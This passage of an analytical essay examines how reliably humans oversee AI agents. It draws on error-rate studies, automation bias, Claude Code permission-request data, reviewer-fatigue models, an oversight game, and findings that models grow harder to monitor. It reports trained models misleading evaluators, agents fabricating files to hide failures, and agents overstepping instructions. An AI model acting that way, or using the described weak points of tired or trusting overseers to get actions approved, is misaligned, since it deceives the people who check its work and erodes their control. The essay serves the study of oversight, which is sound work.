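Comparable probabilities for aviation are harder to find. Kelly and Boring cite estimates that human error contributes to 60–87% of airline accidents, but this range is of little use for estimating how often pilots err, because it leaves out flights without mistakes and flights on which someone caught a mistake in time.

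A second person can catch some of the first person's errors, but how many depends on whether they tend to fail together. THERP, a method from 1983 that engineers still use, expresses this with a simple formula. If k is the second person's normal error rate and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then after the first person has erred, the second errs with probability

d + (1 − d) × k

THERP allows five values of d. For two people who each miss 1% of dangers, the results are:

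| Degree of dependence | Second person misses it too | Chance that both miss a danger |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low (0.05) | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate (0.14) | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High (0.5) | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete (1) | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence makes it about six times as likely that both people miss a danger, although the second check still catches most of the first person's errors. Yang and Park point out that the values of d had no documented basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. They made a first attempt to estimate d from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, d ranged from about 0.2 to 1, well above THERP's "low" value. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and every pair they reported included at least one trial in which both actions failed, which makes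 dependence look stronger. The same student performed both actions, so the results are only a rough guide to two people checking each other.

Another case from Kelly and Boring's course shows how a second check can fail. In 1991, a physicist programmed a radiation machine from a chart lying beside the console. He and a physician then confirmed that the settings matched the chart, which belonged to another patient. They discovered the mistake only after treatment had begun, when an observer asked how long it would last. The physician said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The formal check had missed the error because both of them compared the settings with the wrong chart, but the physician answered the observer from separate knowledge of the patient.

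An interlock, which blocks an action until some condition holds, can provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For example, it might block the deletion of a database until software has confirmed that a separate backup exists. If a person missed 1% of dangerous actions and an interlock stopped 99% of those, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions would get past both. The interlock would work equally well at the end of a long shift or after a year without trouble. But it protects only against dangers that its designers foresaw.

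### Putting the rates into the formulas

Suppose, as before, that one decision in 1,000 could lead to an irreversible disaster, and that an overseer fails at one of three rates: the 0.1% that SPAR-H assumes for simple actions, the 1.1% from the operators' examinations, or the 30% from Wolfe's search for rare targets. If each disaster costs at most 1,000,000, the survival calculation and the bound −δD give:

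| Share of disasters missed | Chance of no disaster in 10,000 decisions | Chance of no disaster in a million | Worst-case average per decision (−δD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | −1 |
| 1.1% | 90% | about 0.002% | −11 |
| 30% | 5% | practically none | −300 |

An overseer as reliable as a nuclear operator would be good enough for many limited uses, such as a project with a few thousand decisions and good backups, but not for supervising millions of decisions if some could be fatal. None of the three rates satisfies Kosoy's requirement that the advisor never enter a trap, or Carey and Everitt's requirement of vigilance with probability 1. Kosoy's earlier theory has a weaker condition, that mistakes become rarer as the planning horizon grows, but to meet it people would have to become more careful as the possible loss increases. The Nairobi experiment gives little reason to expect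 that of an unaided individual.

The error limit is easier to meet. The confident hotel assistant has reason to defer to anyone who errs less than 1.2% of the time, so the examined operators would barely qualify. An overseer who misses 30% of bad bookings could also qualify if she vetoes fewer than about 0.9% of good ones. The low-prevalence effect makes people miss more dangers and raise fewer false alarms, so it can give a confident AI more reason to defer to an overseer while making her less useful as a safeguard.

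All these comparisons make the doubtful assumption that people would err at similar rates when approving an AI's actions. Participants in the search experiments knew what to look for, while an overseer may not know what a harmful proposal looks like. The nuclear operators had trained for the tasks in their examinations and followed written procedures. Failing to carry out a procedure is also a different mistake from approving someone else's bad idea. On the other hand, an overseer can often investigate for as long as she likes, while baggage screeners and operators in an emergency can't. None of these people had an AI recommending an answer, and such recommendations can cause additional errors.

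### How safe industries do better

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from industries where mistakes can kill many people but rarely do. Dale Klein, then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in 2009 that the safety record of US nuclear power was on the whole "very impressive". Yang and Park had to use students' errors because professional operators rarely made any on the simplified simulator. Kelly and Boring add that most human errors have no serious consequences, and that people often correct their own mistakes, or colleagues and safety systems do. An individual's error rate can therefore be much higher than the accident rate.

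This suggests a more plausible way that high stakes could reduce grave mistakes, which is through preparation. When people know in advance that an activity is dangerous, they can spend years training for it, writing procedures and installing interlocks. This can reduce errors even though a person may not think much better at the moment when a decision turns out to matter. The noisily rational model could therefore be roughly right about an organization even if it is wrong about each person in it.

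A company that uses AI agents could do the same for dangers it already understands. It could protect its live databases from deletion, keep backups that no agent can reach, and have a second engineer check high-risk commands using information that didn't come from the agent. Klein warned, however, that an excellent record can lead to complacency. A company also can't prepare for dangers it doesn't foresee, and a capable agent may propose actions that nobody has seen before. The overseer then has only her own judgement in the moment, and the evidence that higher stakes reduce errors is weakest for that kind of judgement.

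## How often do people err when supervising AI?

The radiologists and reactor operators in those studies had no machine recommending an answer. An AI agent writes the requests that its overseer reads, often gives a reason for each, and largely determines how many she has to answer. Most formal theories of deference still treat her error rate as fixed. Studies of people working with AI suggest that it can vary greatly with what the AI advises, how its developers trained it, and how many requests she has already answered.

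### Many chances to slip through

Even a low and constant error rate gives little protection against a large number of harmful proposals. If an overseer independently has a 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is one half after 69 proposals and about 99% after 500. To keep that chance below 1% for all 500, she could miss no more than about one in 50,000.

Independent errors make this worse, although they made committees better. If the 500 proposals were near copies of one another, she might either see through all of them or be fooled by all of them, and the chance that any passed could be as low as 1%. An average of five pass in both cases. Independence therefore makes no difference to the average harm if the harm from each proposal adds up, but it makes her errors much more dangerous if a single success is enough for a disaster.

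A limit on attempts therefore helps as much as a better overseer. In Claude Code, the agent has to go back to asking the user after an automated check blocks three attempts in a row. That check let through about 11% of dangerous commands in a test described below. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, a harmful command would get through within three attempts about 30% of the time, and within 20 attempts about 90% of the time.

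### Following wrong advice

People often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

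| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist it. A wrong rating could be too high as well as too low, so these results don't measure how often an overseer would fail to stop an AI that should be stopped.

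The THERP formula for two people who check each other gives a rough measure of how much the readers depended on the machine. If their error rate with correct suggestions was their normal rate, the degree of dependence d is about 0.45 for very experienced readers and 0.75 for inexperienced ones. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so their normal error rate was higher and d somewhat lower. Even so, the values are close to or above 0.5, which counts as high dependence in THERP.

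Overall accuracy would hide most of this. With an AI that was right 99% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 79% of mammograms correctly, almost the same as with a perfect AI. They would still misrate four out of five of the mammograms the AI got wrong, which are the cases where an overseer is most needed.

### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers. Evaluators had a few minutes to check each answer, either to a question about a long passage or to a programming problem. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, training made them better at convincing the evaluators but not at getting the answer right. The share of wrong answers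 that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, 19% are obviously wrong and 1% are wrong but convincing. Evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 99% of the convincing ones, so at first they accept about 14% of all wrong answers. Each round of training scales each kind of answer's share in proportion to its approval rate. After three rounds, fewer than 2% of answers are wrong, so training appears to have worked. But nearly all of those wrong answers are now the convincing kind, and the evaluators accept about 97% of them. After fifty rounds, about 59% of answers are wrong, and the evaluators' missed-stop rate has risen from 14% to 99% even though their standards haven't changed.

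Real training is more complicated, and the models that Wen and colleagues used are long out of date. Later work is consistent with their finding but does not repeat the measurement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. In another study it cites, users gave good ratings to conversations with Claude that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. A third study found that agents sometimes conceal a failure, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. These results make it more plausible that approval is a poor training signal, but none of them shows how much the error rates of today's overseers have changed.

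Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well. If developers count her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer less reason to look closely. Nobody has yet measured the whole loop. Developers could interrupt it by independently checking whether a sample of approved actions were right.

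### People approving an agent's actions

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Before it made automated checks the default in Claude Code, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

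Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a missed-stop rate of 86.4%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic's figures suggest that these testers would have made up for very few of the automated check's mistakes. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Using both would have cut the number of missed commands from 116 to 110.

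Suppose again that one decision in 1,000 could lead to an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one would be:

| Who reviews the commands | Share of dangerous commands missed | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Testers alone | 86.4% | about 0.02% |
| Automated check alone | 11.0% | 33% |
| Both | 10.4% | 35% |

The testers may have done worse than people do at work. They weren't using their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The study is also weak evidence about an engineer who reviews one important change to a live database and expects trouble. Anthropic wrote that an earlier version of the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.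 In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission requests in ordinary use, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People seem more willing to disagree when they see a whole plan than when they see a single command, although a plan also gives them more matters of taste to object to.

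Another comparison used sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a method, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

These figures can be used to test roughly whether an AI has reason to ask such a user. If nearly all real requests are harmless, a 97% approval rate implies a false-stop rate of about 3%. A user who blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones is about 4.5 times as likely to block a dangerous command as a harmless one. That ratio is above the unsure hotel assistant's threshold of 2.25 but far below the confident one's threshold of 81. The calculation combines data from paid testers and ordinary users, and it ignores the size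 of each mistake.

### An overseer who tires

The testers' decline over a session raises the question of how many requests an agent should send to one person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability depends on how much she has already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that she catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions she has reviewed and C is her capacity. She catches every dangerous action until she has reviewed C actions. Each further review lowers r by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, r is 50% at her 50th review and 20% from her 65th onward.

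An automatic filter gives every action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends her the rest. If the filter sends too few, it lets dangerous actions run unseen. If it sends too many, routine requests exhaust her before she reaches the dangerous ones. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, chosen to be hard to judge, of which 83 needed approval or blocking:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
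|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking the reviewer about every action is less safe than letting some actions run without review. That conclusion follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't measure on people. He credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier research. The model also doesn't include rest. If five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, split the 125 actions evenly, none would tire and they would catch everything. So the model supports short shifts as much as it supports fewer requests.

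Its most doubtful assumption about the human is that she makes no mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so protecting the attention of people like them would help only a little.

An error rate also requires agreement about what counts as an error. Turan labelled the 125 actions alone, then had a language model label them again in three roles. The model labelled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. If people differ as much, an approval that one engineer counts as an error may seem sensible to another.

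### An AI that learns when to ask

In Turan's model, the filter's threshold stays the same however tired the reviewer becomes. In *The Oversight Game*, the AI and the human instead learn together when oversight is worthwhile. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee. If the AI asks and she oversees, she can replace its action or shut it down. Otherwise the AI's action goes ahead, so she can't override an AI that doesn't ask.

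*The Oversight Game* proves that, under two conditions, whenever the AI benefits from acting instead of asking, acting leaves the human no worse off (Theorem 1). First, their incentives must share a common component, so that any change by one player that raises that player's own payoff raises the common component by the same amount. Second, being asked must bring the human no separate benefit (the ask-burden assumption). The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits the AI benefits the human by definition. The hard part is writing a reward that captures the human's interests. The proposed reward subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each question and each act of oversight, so someone has to list the unsafe actions.

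Theorem 2 assumes that the two players can behave in some way that never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such ways, one requires the least total asking and overseeing, and neither player alone can reduce that total while keeping the outcome safe.

In a simulated test, an AI learned an efficient route across a grid, and researchers then put lava in its way. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know where the AI was going, so when she intervened she picked a safe move at random. The share of unsafe outcomes fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the AI and the human both ended up intervening in about 28% of steps. A second test used 144 scenarios with everyday tools, such as a smart lock that the AI might open for the wrong guests. After training, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

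The "human" in that second test was another language model, trained for the purpose, which chose to oversee in 99.8% of the risky situations. The rules also guaranteed a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the overseer looked. The game therefore assumes a human who never misses a danger once she is looking, though she doesn't need to know the best course of action. If she misses some dangers, there may be no perfectly safe way to behave, and Theorem 2 would then not apply.

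The AI might keep asking the overseer even if she is not competent enough. In the lava test, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.2 for a question and an act of oversight together. If we ignore later steps, asking about an action that is certain to be unsafe reduces the expected penalty as long as the overseer catches more than 0.4% of such actions. An AI that has learned to ask at the right moments is therefore very weak evidence that its overseer is competent enough. The players also learned partly from unsafe outcomes, which would be unacceptable where a mistake could be irreversible. In those settings, they would have to practise in a simulation first.

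### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Fatigue lasts for hours, but an overseer might also become less capable over months. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare times they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or learn about the task. Beginners may never learn enough to notice a mistake.

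The evidence that relying on AI makes people worse at supervising it is suggestive but mostly indirect. Some developers report losing touch with the code they review. In one study that the review cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that the developers had lost any skill. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help, but this doesn't show that they would be worse at catching the AI's errors.

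Changes in how people use agents are equally hard to interpret. New users of Claude Code let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Those users may have become complacent, or may have learned which tasks the agent handles well.

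If skill does depend on practice, a person may stay competent because the AI keeps asking her. The ask-burden assumption in *The Oversight Game* rules out this benefit. An AI that learned to ask as rarely as possible could save her effort but leave her unable to help when it needed her.

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and the design of software. Several deal with problems described above:

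- The overseer records her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that she can't simply adopt it.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of asking about each command.
- The organization plants known errors in the agent's work. If she misses them, she takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
- She regularly does the underlying work without AI.
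- The person who approves an action isn't someone who gains from its going ahead, and managers don't reward her for approving quickly.

Enforced breaks and separate roles work even when the overseer doesn't notice that her judgement is slipping. But nobody has tested the full list of measures together on people who supervise agents. Monitoring how quickly someone approves requests is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. And there is some evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

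One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs the person to follow and authorize a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail. One way people are already adapting is by having agents ask for permission less often. In Anthropic's records, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

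### Models that are harder to monitor

Overseers now get much of their help from other AI systems that read an agent's actions and written reasoning and alert them to problems. That help may be getting weaker. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The findings come from the institute's tests of leading models before release.

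OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion about written reasoning a month earlier. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they caution that they measured imperfect proxies for monitorability. An automated check that looks only at actions, as Claude Code's does, should be less affected by this problem. But if monitors that read reasoning catch less, either the other checks will have to improve or people will have to stop more of the dangerous actions themselves.

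### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them, and that they stay alert to automation bias. The Act as adopted requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

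The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Even then, they won't apply to many agents. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent that maintains a website would probably not qualify.

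The Act sets no maximum error rate for the overseer, and no widely known technical standard appears to set one either. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in writing them could weaken the limits on agents. A maximum rate would mean little unless the standard also specified the test conditions, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later on.
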